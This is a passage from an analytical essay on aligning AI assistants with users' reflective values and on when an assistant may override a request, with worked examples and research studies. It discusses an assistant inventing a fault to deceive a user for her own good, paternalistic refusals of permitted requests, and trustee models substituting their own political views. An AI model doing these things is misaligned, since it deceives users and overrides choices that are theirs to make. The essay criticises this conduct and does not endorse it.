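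Owen had this difficulty. He wants to be a partner for reasons that sound like his father's. If an assistant asked him what he paid attention to last Thursday, he might describe a shy girl on the team he coaches who had finally started calling for the ball. If it asked the same question about his work, he might talk only about where partnership would put him among the people he trained with. The assistant would learn far more from these answers than from his request, though they wouldn't prove that he should keep coaching.

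Ana could tell the assistant about a late conversation she was glad she had. Perhaps she was trying out an idea without worrying about how it sounded. That would be a reason to talk, but not specifically at midnight, so the assistant could offer the same kind of conversation in the afternoon. If she can't think of anything she valued in most of her late chats, that is some evidence that they are lapses.

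The method's weakness is that it still depends on what people say about themselves, now in a calm interview with a language model. Ruth would have described her honesty well in the clinic. People can also adopt an interviewer's suggestions. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem with systems that store values as ordinary text, because nobody can easily tell a user's own view from one that the model proposed and she accepted. The same criticism applies to a values card drafted by a chatbot. The 89% figures do not show that the cards were accurate, because people often approve of flattering descriptions.

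Its supporters can reply that a card is at least open to inspection. Ana can read hers, object to it and have it changed, which she can't do with a reward model. The definition also excludes political slogans and goals that are only means to something else, such as getting rich. This reply addresses the worry about slogans well, but the worry about flattery less well, since a person may be slow to object to a card that makes her sound wise. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "still mostly theoretical" and say it is an open question how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

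### A floor that preferences cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan think the trouble goes deeper than poor listening. In their view, even coherent and widely shared preferences often lead societies to fail, so a system shouldn't take its basic standards from preferences at all. They propose a fixed floor with four parts:

- Competence: the system solves the user's actual problem. Evaluators judge it by results, such as whether a business survives or a relationship recovers, and not by whether the user liked the advice.
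- Accuracy: it is right about the facts, as measured by tests of forecasting and calibration (whether things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time).
- Honesty: it doesn't say things that its own estimates mark as false or misleading in order to win approval.
- Lawfulness: it doesn't help people fabricate evidence, pay bribes or otherwise escape rules that should bind everyone.

The system's objective is competence, and its constraints are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It looks for the most effective help that meets all three, and declines if no answer does. It never accepts a little dishonesty in exchange for a better result. Within these constraints, it can adapt to people's customs and to their views on questions such as how much weight to give family against independence.

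The floor would help Tom, because an approving rating for a message that inflamed the quarrel would not count. It would also prevent an assistant from agreeing with Ana that late nights do her no harm, or from lying to her about the time to get her to go to bed, even if the lie would work. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant should keep talking to her at midnight, when her goals conflict. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results matter, and they treat a choice between conflicting goals as a legitimate trade-off.

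Critics may say that the floor is a set of contested values, a product of the Western Enlightenment presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part can be judged by something other than people's preferences. The accuracy of a statement, for example, depends on the facts and doesn't change with public opinion. They add that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, much as the philosopher John Rawls argued that some goods are useful whatever else a person wants.

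The reply is convincing about accuracy, since the number of pages Ana writes tomorrow will be a fact, whatever anyone believes about sleep. It is less convincing about competence, because evaluators can't judge advice by its results until someone has picked which result counts. Kazeev and Phan themselves note that educational advice could be scored on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. For honesty, evaluators can test whether a system said something it considered false, but they can't use the test to show that a kind falsehood is worse than a painful truth.

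Kazeev and Phan also seem to expect more from the floor than its four parts provide. They credit its commitments with keeping an AI system from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. Yet they report that parents may lawfully use corporal punishment at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant could give parents there accurate, honest and lawful advice on corporal punishment that produced the obedience they asked for. Kazeev and Phan could answer that the advice is incompetent because it harms children's health. That is a good reason to refuse, but it assumes that the child's health matters more than the parents' goal, which many parents would dispute.

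### Limits on changing the person

So far, each proposal has treated Ana's values as independent of the assistant. If she talks to it every night for a year, it may change them. Kanwal and Tran describe a formal model of this by Micah Carroll and colleagues. In the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step, each action changes the situation and earns a reward under a fixed rule. In Carroll's version, the person's current preferences supply the rule and are also part of the situation, so the system's actions can change the standard by which the person judges them.

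An invented example shows why that matters. Ana is a student who currently cares most about her thesis. Depending on what the assistant does this term, she could stay that way, come to love late-night conversations, or come to care most about her friends. The numbers are ratings of how good each course of action would seem to each of these three possible Anas.

| What the assistant does | Studious Ana | Talkative Ana | Sociable Ana |
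|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sorts her notes, which leaves her studious | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Talks to her every night, which makes her talkative | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Keeps urging her to see friends, which makes her sociable | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The assistant should sort her notes if it follows her present preferences. Under the preferences she would end up with, sorting her notes scores 6, nightly talk 8 and friends 9. A system that aims for high ratings at the end can therefore do better by making her easier to satisfy. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods already involve an unstated choice about which preferences to serve. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people showed early on, RLHF favours the ones they have after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour immediate engagement.

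Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. In the example, nightly talk fails because studious Ana prefers doing nothing, by 5 to 2. Urging her to see friends also fails, by 5 to 4, although many people would call that change growth. Only sorting her notes and doing nothing pass. If Ana could also become someone who thinks a scholar should sort her own notes, sorting them for her would fail too. Doing nothing always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often in real situations.

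Their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, accepts that assistants will influence people and tries to limit how. The system looks for whatever improves a person's experienced well-being, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it doesn't set her immediate wants, goals, identity and values too strongly against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she doesn't wish that it had taken some other course that was readily available.
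- Bounded influence: her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been otherwise.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect what she wants don't get worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Nightly talk would probably violate inner coherence, because it strengthens a want that works against Ana's thesis. It could still pass the test of reflective endorsement, because talkative Ana makes that judgement at the end of the term, and she is delighted. This is the same problem Carlsmith found with idealised selves who approve of whatever produced them.

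Much therefore depends on bounded influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences Ana is expected to have on day t with the assistant and those she would have under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period to stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) to stay below a maximum. If the assistant shifts her preferences by 2 points on the first day and never again, that single change uses up 200 points of the budget over 100 days. They intend the daily maximum to limit the speed of change, but their definition limits the distance from the baseline instead. With a maximum of 10, the assistant could shift her preferences by 10 points overnight.

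Better formulas could fix this, but choosing a baseline is harder. If the baseline is Ana without an assistant, it includes the videos that keep her up now, and helping her give them up would count as influence. If it is Ana with a good human tutor, the system is allowed to change her much more. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence. They also say that deciding which changes are improvements requires further value judgements.

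Kanwal and Tran can fairly reply that designers make those judgements anyway. An assistant that talks to Ana every night affects her whether or not anyone has written down a baseline, and a written baseline is easier to dispute. They also want stricter requirements only for systems with more influence, so the requirements for a translation tool would be light. But their proposal is a sketch with no experiment behind it, and nobody yet knows how to measure the distances it depends on.

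### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Similar ideas appear in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. Anthropic's test for reliance on Claude is whether the user would approve of it on reflection, which in Ana's case means whether she would approve of turning to Claude for company at midnight. OpenAI's rule that a predicted decision doesn't count as the user's own resembles Carlsmith's point that a person still has to choose. The rule limits how far a model may act on what it predicts a wiser Ana would decide.

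Both documents are instructions to a model, and they are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what their assistants do. Both companies use them in training, so they should have some effect, but how much would have to be measured. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its method aligned the models with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

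Written principles also leave a lot open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student asking a system instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could help him pass by giving the answers, help him learn by refusing, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to him. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do. This criticism applies most to short lists of principles. The companies' documents are longer, and OpenAI's includes worked cases such as the chocolate cake, but a model still has to determine whether Ana's midnight chat resembles the cake case.

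The best evidence about how assistants behave in this area comes from studies of conversations, such as one that found occasional disempowering answers from Claude. The conversations in that study date from December 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models. To find out whether an assistant now respects what people would endorse on reflection, researchers would need to follow up with those people after they had reflected.

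### Evidence and correction

The proposals differ in how much a system would have to know, and in who could tell it that it had got something wrong.

| Target | What the system needs to know | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised values | What Ana would want after improvements that she hasn't undergone | Whoever chose the improvements, or Ana if she may refuse the result |
| Role standards | What people agree a good assistant does, and which role it has at the moment | The parties to the agreement, or the company until there is one |
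| Structured values | What Ana attends to in each kind of situation | Ana, for her own card; other participants, for a shared graph |
| Fixed floor | The facts, its own confidence and the later results of its advice | Auditors, researchers and regulators; Ana, for her goal |
| Limits on preference change | How her preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under the baseline | Whoever sets the baseline and the limits |

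Evidence for the fixed floor is the easiest to collect, at least for accuracy, because developers already test models on facts. Judging competence by results takes longer, because someone has to find out months later whether Ana handed in her thesis. Evidence for limits on preference change is the hardest to get, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant. Researchers would have to compare groups, which would tell them little about any one person.

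Most of the proposals also leave much power with the developer. Kazeev and Phan come closest to a remedy, since they want developers to publish each version of the floor with the reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. An outsider could use that process to show that an assistant gives bad information about sleep. It would be much harder to show that a company had chosen the wrong baseline for Ana's preferences, or the wrong kind of reflection for her idealised self.

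Ana is in the best position to correct a values card or a single small step of idealisation. For example, an assistant can ask her at breakfast whether she is glad about last night's conversation, and she can say no. But if the assistant relies on its own prediction of what she would say after long reflection, she cannot show that the prediction is wrong.

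## When a system may act against what a person asks for

An assistant that predicts what a wiser Ana would want could use that prediction to overrule her. Suppose it is midnight, she has asked it to keep chatting, and it is fairly sure she would be better off asleep. It could refuse and tell her why, remind her of her plan and then do as she asks, or pretend to have a technical fault and end the conversation.

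### Refusing, reminding and pretending

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, in the belief that it will do her good. Refusing to chat fits this definition if Ana never asked for a limit, though it is a mild case because she can open another chatbot. The motive also matters. If the company shut down the service every night to save on computing, she would lose the same conversation, but nobody would be treating her as unable to decide how to spend her evening.

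Reminding Ana of her plan is persuasion, which means giving someone reasons they can weigh and reject. The reminder is true and relevant, and Ana still makes the decision.

Inventing a fault is manipulative because it bypasses Ana's judgement by deceiving her, as playing on her guilt or loneliness would. It is also paternalistic because the assistant lies for her benefit. Ana can argue with a refusal, complain about it or change the settings, but she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. She may also spend ten minutes restarting her router to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

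Wording can turn a reminder into manipulation, even if the reminder is true. The assistant would be manipulating Ana if it told her that her supervisor is probably losing patience with her and chose those words because they frighten her.

### The argument for refusing

The case for an honest refusal has four premises.

1. Ana's reflective wish is clear.
2. She will fail to act on it unless the assistant intervenes.
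3. The assistant knows both of these things.
4. She has authorised the intervention, or would.

Conclusion: the assistant may refuse to chat.

Her wish to be asleep by eleven is clear enough if she still holds it at midnight, but she may not want anyone to enforce it. Many people would rather miss a goal than have someone hold them to it. Owen says just as clearly that he wants to become a partner, and he may be wrong about that.

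The premise that Ana is likely to fail without the refusal is incomplete, because she must also be likely to succeed with it. If she responds to the refusal by watching videos until one in the morning, she loses the conversation and gets no extra sleep.

An assistant that usually recognises when a person is lapsing can still be wrong in many of its refusals. Suppose Ana asks to keep talking on 100 nights. On 30 of them she is lapsing, and on the other 70 she has decided to stay up. If the assistant recognises 80% of the lapses and mistakes 20% of the deliberate nights for lapses, it refuses her on 24 nights when she is lapsing and 14 when she isn't, so more than a third of its refusals are errors. If it asked her a question instead, each error would delay her by a few seconds rather than end an evening she had chosen.

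That leaves authorisation, which depends mostly on the words "or would". If a neighbour borrows Ana's bicycle because he thinks she would have agreed, he may be right, but he doesn't have her permission. Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted when she is unconscious and they can't ask, but Ana is awake and typing, so the system can ask her.

### Reasons to leave the choice to her

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good justifies reasoning or pleading with her, but not compelling her. One of his grounds was that she knows her circumstances and feelings far better than an outsider, who has to rely on generalisations that may not fit her. Another was that people develop judgement by using it.

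Dworkin pointed out in his essay *Paternalism* (1972) that the argument from knowledge can't support an absolute rule, because outsiders sometimes do know better. He thought Mill also relied on the idea that the ability to choose is part of being a person, whether or not one chooses well. Even so, Dworkin accepted some paternalism as insurance that rational people would take out against their own irrationality. He had in mind decisions that are dangerous, hard to reverse, or made under extreme pressure. Whoever interferes must carry a heavy burden of proof and use the means that restrict liberty least, even if they cost more. Refusing to talk to Ana would fail these conditions, since she can recover from one late night and asking her a question would restrict her less.

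Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguished two positions that are both called paternalism. Hard paternalism would protect competent adults from choices they make freely and with full knowledge. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. In Mill's earlier example of soft paternalism, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

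Suppose Ana, furious after a bad meeting, tells her assistant at one in the morning to email her supervisor that she is quitting her thesis. A soft paternalist would let the assistant ask whether she wants to wait until after breakfast. If she calmly answers that she has been planning this for a month, only a hard paternalist would have the assistant refuse.

Soft paternalism could easily override Mill's principle entirely, because people make many of their choices when they are tired or tempted, and an eager assistant could call all of them involuntary. Feinberg's answer was that the more harmful and irreversible an act is, the more voluntary it has to be. Ana's request for another half hour of talk is voluntary enough to grant, but the email has to meet a higher standard.

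### An engine that corrects for bias

In *Liberal AI*, Cass Sunstein (2026), who helped to popularise nudges, argues for "choice engines", AI systems authorised or required by law that would help people choose despite poor information and behavioural biases. He is concerned with what economists call internalities, the harm people do to their future selves, such as Ana's tired mornings. Since people care about different things, he wants the engines to personalise their help and preserve a high degree of freedom of choice. At eleven, an engine might show Ana "stop here" as the first option, with "keep talking" just below it.

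In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein says that when people differ, measures that preserve freedom often have an advantage over bans. The welfare argument for compulsion is stronger if most people make the same mistake, while leaving people alone makes sense if they are well informed and unbiased. Some late-night users are procrastinating and others work night shifts, so a single midnight cut-off would suit few of them.

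Asking people to decide can also be an imposition. Sunstein observes in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people often want someone they trust to decide for them, and that insisting they decide themselves may be paternalistic. If Ana has told her assistant to stop at midnight without consulting her, asking her every night whether to stop overrides her request.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* appeals to Mill to criticize the proposal. It argues that Sunstein takes up Mill's point about knowledge but neglects his point about practice. Someone who follows an engine's advice about cars, insurance and careers for ten years may benefit from every decision but end up unable to judge whether the advice is good. She can still opt out, but she has lost the skill that would make opting out useful. The engine also has to decide what counts as a bias and what as a preference. As she comes to want what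 it recommends, its picture of her ideal self gets harder to challenge.

Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. This is a reason to worry about relying on a chatbot for answers. However, the harm depended on the kind of help students got, since most of the loss disappeared with a version of the chatbot that gave hints and withheld solutions.

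The objection about practice also applies more to Owen than to Ana. Ana has already judged that she should sleep, and the engine would help her act on that. Owen hasn't worked out whether he wants to be a partner, and an engine that settled it for him would do the thinking he needs to do himself. The objection about who defines a bias is harder to answer, because it raises the old problem of identifying what a person would consistently choose if they made no mistakes. Showing an option to continue doesn't solve that problem.

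*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI systems should promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and names paternalism as the danger in doing so. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to align her actions with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. The distinction depends on actual consent, which Ana would have to give before midnight.

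### Binding oneself in advance

Psychiatry has tested something similar with psychiatric advance directives, which a person with bipolar disorder, for example, can write while she is well. The directive records which treatments she accepts or refuses in a crisis, and it may name someone to speak for her. Doctors usually consult it once they judge that she has lost capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the decision. In the strongest form, called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive, she asks them to admit or treat her even if she objects. It is named after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore his pleas.

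Few people have a directive, though many want one, so the intention-action gap also affects people trying to guard against a later crisis. In 2006, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Between 4% and 13% had completed a directive, depending on the city, and roughly 70% said they would like to if somebody helped them. The same group then ran a trial with 469 patients, in which 61% of those offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others.

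Directives may also reduce coercion. In 2022, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues reported a French trial of 394 people with serious mental illness. Within a year, 27% of those who had a peer worker's help in writing a directive had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of those who received usual care. The peer worker's support may explain some of that difference. The trial also used ordinary directives, so it doesn't show that self-binding ones work. The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives in law since 2008, but much of the research on them concerns attitudes. In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, published in 2021, 82% endorsed the idea.

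It is difficult to decide whether a patient may revoke an advance directive during a crisis. If she can cancel it at any time, it can fail in the crisis she wrote it for. If she can't, doctors may have to use force on her while she is refusing, because of what she said earlier. American states have different rules on this. Washington State lets the patient choose, when she writes the directive, whether she can revoke it after losing capacity.

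All of this relies on a judgement that the patient had capacity when she signed and lacks it now. Ana has capacity both on Sunday, when she tells her assistant to refuse her after midnight whatever she says, and on Tuesday at midnight, when she tells it to forget the rule. Because she asked to be refused, the assistant can hold her to the rule on the terms she set, as long as it is honest that it is refusing. Those terms might include a waiting period before a cancellation takes effect, but they can't make the rule permanent. She also couldn't have foreseen everything on Sunday, so if she writes at half past twelve because she has chest pains, the assistant should answer.

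### Models that vote in someone's interest

A similar dispute in politics is whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for what he judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both delegates and trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies for 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on policies that divide experts, such as immigration and universal healthcare, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that person over time,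 and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

The researchers tried two formulas. In one, the model gave each vote a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the formula multiplied each period's score by α once for every period of delay. With α = 1 the last period counts as much as the first, and with α = 0.5 it counts for 1/32 as much. The other formula used one short-term score and one long-term score:

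U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score)

Here a low α favours the long term. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a no vote scores 60 and 50. The trustee votes yes if α is below 0.6 and no if it is above, so changing α can change the vote even when nothing about the voter has changed.

The trustees moved toward the experts on issues where the experts agreed. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the imaginary voters to nearly all of them. GPT-4o mini was the exception. Its trustee votes were on average further from the experts, and its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

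The trustees' votes on contested policies moved toward the models' own opinions. The researchers had first asked each model what it would support with no voter in mind. The figures below show the share of votes on these policies that matched the model's own answer.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
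| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to 62% among Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic ones. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also shifted much more than those with incomes over $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias, but the trustees may just have reverted to their own opinions. Every model's default already matched the experts on the five consensus topics, so reverting would have produced much the same pattern in both sets. The experiment doesn't separate this from careful thought about a voter's future. It also had no real voters, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. The models are also older,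 and may differ from current ones in how far they impose their defaults.

Whether an assistant may act against a request depends a lot on whether experts agree about the question, as with fluoridation, or disagree, as with immigration. Experts broadly agree that sleep is good for students, but they have no agreed view on whether Owen should prefer a partnership to a football team. An assistant that acted as his trustee on that choice might well substitute its own view.

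### Welcome advice, unwelcome action

People don't necessarily want an adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts close relationships first, the researchers assumed that her values favoured family time, and three chatbots replied:

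- The first recommended family time because being present is a way of caring for the children.
- The second also recommended family time, but because it would leave her free for a bigger offer later.
- The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for the children.

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the favoured decision. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only the decision in 29%.

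This result only tentatively supports having an assistant question Ana's plans in her own terms, because the researchers worked out the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would really do. Some people who value family may have been leaning toward the promotion, in which case the third adviser was agreeing with them.

The participants then chose whether to use one of the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when deciding which one to consult, 27% when deciding which one would draft a message to a friend, and 38% when deciding which one would act for them. Their preference for the adviser that shared their values but not their decision also weakened, and they didn't reliably prefer any adviser over the others. Participants hadn't seen how the advisers would handle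 these tasks, which may explain some of the change. But consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the tasks don't explain why people were so much less willing to let an adviser act.

In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues found that people with stronger value priorities were more likely to turn down help with consulting and drafting. The third with the strongest priorities chose no adviser in 41% of drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. So if Ana enjoys being challenged about her bedtime, it would be a mistake to treat her enjoyment as permission to enforce the bedtime.

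### The attraction of a helpful lie

Training a system on approval teaches it to flatter, which is a reason to grade it on whether people's lives go better instead. Kazeev and Phan want evaluators to judge competence by results, but they recognize that a system graded only on outcomes would learn to lie whenever lying worked, because people often do better with somewhat inflated beliefs. A patient who is overconfident in a treatment is more likely to keep taking it, and a runner who overestimates her readiness may finish her training. If Ana sleeps more after the system invents a fault than after it honestly reminds her, inventing the fault earns the higher score.

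Making honesty one item in the score wouldn't prevent this. If a lie loses 5 points and a good night's sleep earns 8, the system still lies. This is why Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint. They compare flattery and benevolent deception as mirror images, with flattery serving approval and benevolent deception serving outcomes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a system as misaligned if it deceives people in what it takes to be their own interest.

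The constraint leaves some cases unclear. Kazeev and Phan allow a system to do what an honest doctor may do, such as choosing what to emphasise and when to bring it up, but their definition of honesty rules out being strategically incomplete to win approval. An assistant that shows Ana her worst mornings after late nights and leaves out the good ones has told her nothing false, but it has selected the facts to get a result. A fair test is whether the selection would still have its effect if the assistant told her how it chose those mornings.

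### One judgement, millions of evenings

An assistant's misjudgments can affect far more people than a friend's. Suppose an assistant refuses requests from 10 million people a week at midnight because it judges that they should sleep. If it is wrong about 5% of them, it spoils 500,000 evenings a week, making the same kind of mistake each time. A person's friends make different mistakes, and one may correct another. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general shift toward trustee-like systems could concentrate decision-making among the companies that provide the models. Their results suggest that the errors would also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For example, an assistant following a rule that suits office workers could tell a night-shift nurse to go to bed every evening.

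The provider's financial interests may also affect its judgment about what is good for users. A provider that earns money from long sessions may conclude that lonely people benefit from late-night company, while one that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing may conclude that they need sleep. Either conclusion could be sincere, since motivated reasoning affects companies' staff as well as users. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, warns that self-interested or badly informed people might run choice engines, and he wants legal safeguards against deceptive and manipulative ones.

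Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause such harm. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect.

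The invented fault would probably still be legal. It deceives Ana and changes what she does, but going to bed early is hardly a significant harm, and being tired or lonely at midnight isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. Her main protection against a kind lie is therefore the company's own honesty rule, and she would need some way to find out that there was never a fault.

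## Designing systems that help people act on their values

An assistant can help Ana earlier in the day, while she still wants to be asleep by eleven, rather than only obeying or refusing her at midnight. The right help depends on what goes wrong. Ana needs something that changes the situation she faces when she chooses, Tom needs his facts checked, and Owen may need someone to question his goal before anyone helps him reach it. Most of the experiments concern problems like Ana's.

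### Deciding beforehand

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, names a situation and what the person will do when it arises. For example, Ana, who intends to sleep more, might plan, "If I have brushed my teeth, I will leave my phone in the kitchen." According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, such a plan makes people quicker to notice the situation and links it to the act, which then follows almost automatically. This should help people who forget their intentions. It may also help Ana, who remembers hers but reconsiders it every night. The videos on her phone still tempt her as much, but she no longer has to weigh them against sleep with the phone in her hand.

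The best-known estimate, from 2006, puts the effect of these plans on reaching goals at d = 0.65. With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan would do better than about 74% of people without one. A more recent analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 for different kinds of outcome, including thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people strongly wanted the goal. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies of nearly 13,000 children and found an effect of 0.31.

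The effect of planning also looks larger when people report their own behaviour. The meta-analysis on mental contrasting cites a review of health behaviour in which planning had effects of 0.19 to 0.77 in self-reports, but only 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured behaviour objectively. By the objective figures, the average planner does better than 56% to 64% of people who don't plan. That benefit is worth the minute that planning takes, but Ana should still expect to stay up late some nights.

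### Better plans, weaker intentions

People often write poor plans when they have to do it alone. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot could help. In December 2024, 543 adults in Britain each spent 10 to 15 minutes choosing a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and making an if-then plan for it. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of five chatbots:

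- Instructions only: it explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then accepted whatever the person typed.
- Script: it led the person through the steps one at a time, using fixed messages and no language model.
- Script with examples: OpenAI's GPT-4o added three examples suited to the person's goal at each step.
- Script with feedback: GPT-4o pointed out what was missing and moved on only when the person had supplied it.
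- Everything: it combined the script, the examples and the feedback.

Independent coders scored the goals and plans, and participants rated their own commitment and intention to act.

| Chatbot | How specific the goal was (0–4) | Quality of the plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Script | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
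| Script with examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Script with feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Everything | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The script alone produced about half of the improvement in plans, and feedback produced the rest. Tailored examples added nothing to the script. But intention to act was about half a standard deviation weaker among people who used the full chatbot than among those who only read instructions. The chatbot users' commitment was probably lower too. The averages differ by 0.26, although the researchers estimated a drop of 0.10 in their test, which could be due to chance.

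Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations for the loss of commitment. Working out when and where to train may make the effort of a marathon more vivid. People may also feel that a plan isn't really theirs if a chatbot kept correcting it. Some may have discovered that they didn't much want the goal, in which case losing commitment is useful, and it might be the best result a planning session could have for Owen.

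The experiment stopped before anyone had to act on a plan, so it can't show whether the better plans made up for the weaker intentions, and they might not. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, behaviour changed by just over half as much as intentions did. At that rate, a drop of half a standard deviation in intention would reduce behaviour by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly what a good if-then plan adds. This is a crude comparison between very different studies, but it is a reason not to judge a coaching product by the quality of its plans.

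Schimpf and colleagues cite a trial by Terblanche and colleagues in which people with a chatbot coach did about as well at reaching their goals as people with a human coach. Both groups did better than people who received only information. In 2025 Matthew Jörke and colleagues reported a four-week trial of Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach. The 54 participants became more active whether or not their version included the coach, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Those with the coach said they enjoyed exercise more. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but it gives no evidence that talking with the coach got people to exercise more.

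### Limits that people evade and limits that they abandon

Ana can ignore a plan without penalty, but a commitment device adds one. In 2010 the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published a trial of such a device in the Philippines, which offered smokers a savings account. A smoker paid money in for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back, and if he failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Even so, smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only those who signed up, about 27 in every 100 of them quit because of it.

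Limits on phone use are more popular, perhaps because people have less to lose. *Digital Addiction* (Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants could set daily time limits for their apps, which took effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, having this option reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They had no financial reason to set limits, so this is further evidence that many people want protection from their own later choices.

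A designer still has to decide how strict a limit should be. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between how strict a tool is and whether people keep using it. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss a limit with a tap, so they often do. The program Freedom can block websites with no way round the block, but users can get frustrated and stop using it. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more while people keep using them. Users of HabitLab, a research tool with obstacles of varying difficulty, tended to start with hard obstacles and drift toward easier ones, though they still hoped to return to the hard ones.

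The present-bias model shows why both extremes fail. Suppose the tiredness from a late chat is a harm of 10 to Ana, but at midnight she counts it as 5. She also has to make an effort, such as typing a long code, to get past her limit.

- With no effort, she stays up whenever the chat is worth more than 5 to her. A calm Ana would do so only if it were worth more than 10.
- With an effort of 2, she stays up when the chat is worth more than 7. The limit stops some of the lapses.
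- With an effort of 5, she stays up on exactly the nights that a calm Ana would choose, although she has to make the effort each time.
- With an effort of 8, she gives up chats worth 11 or 12, which she would have been right to have. After a few such nights she has good reason to uninstall the limit.

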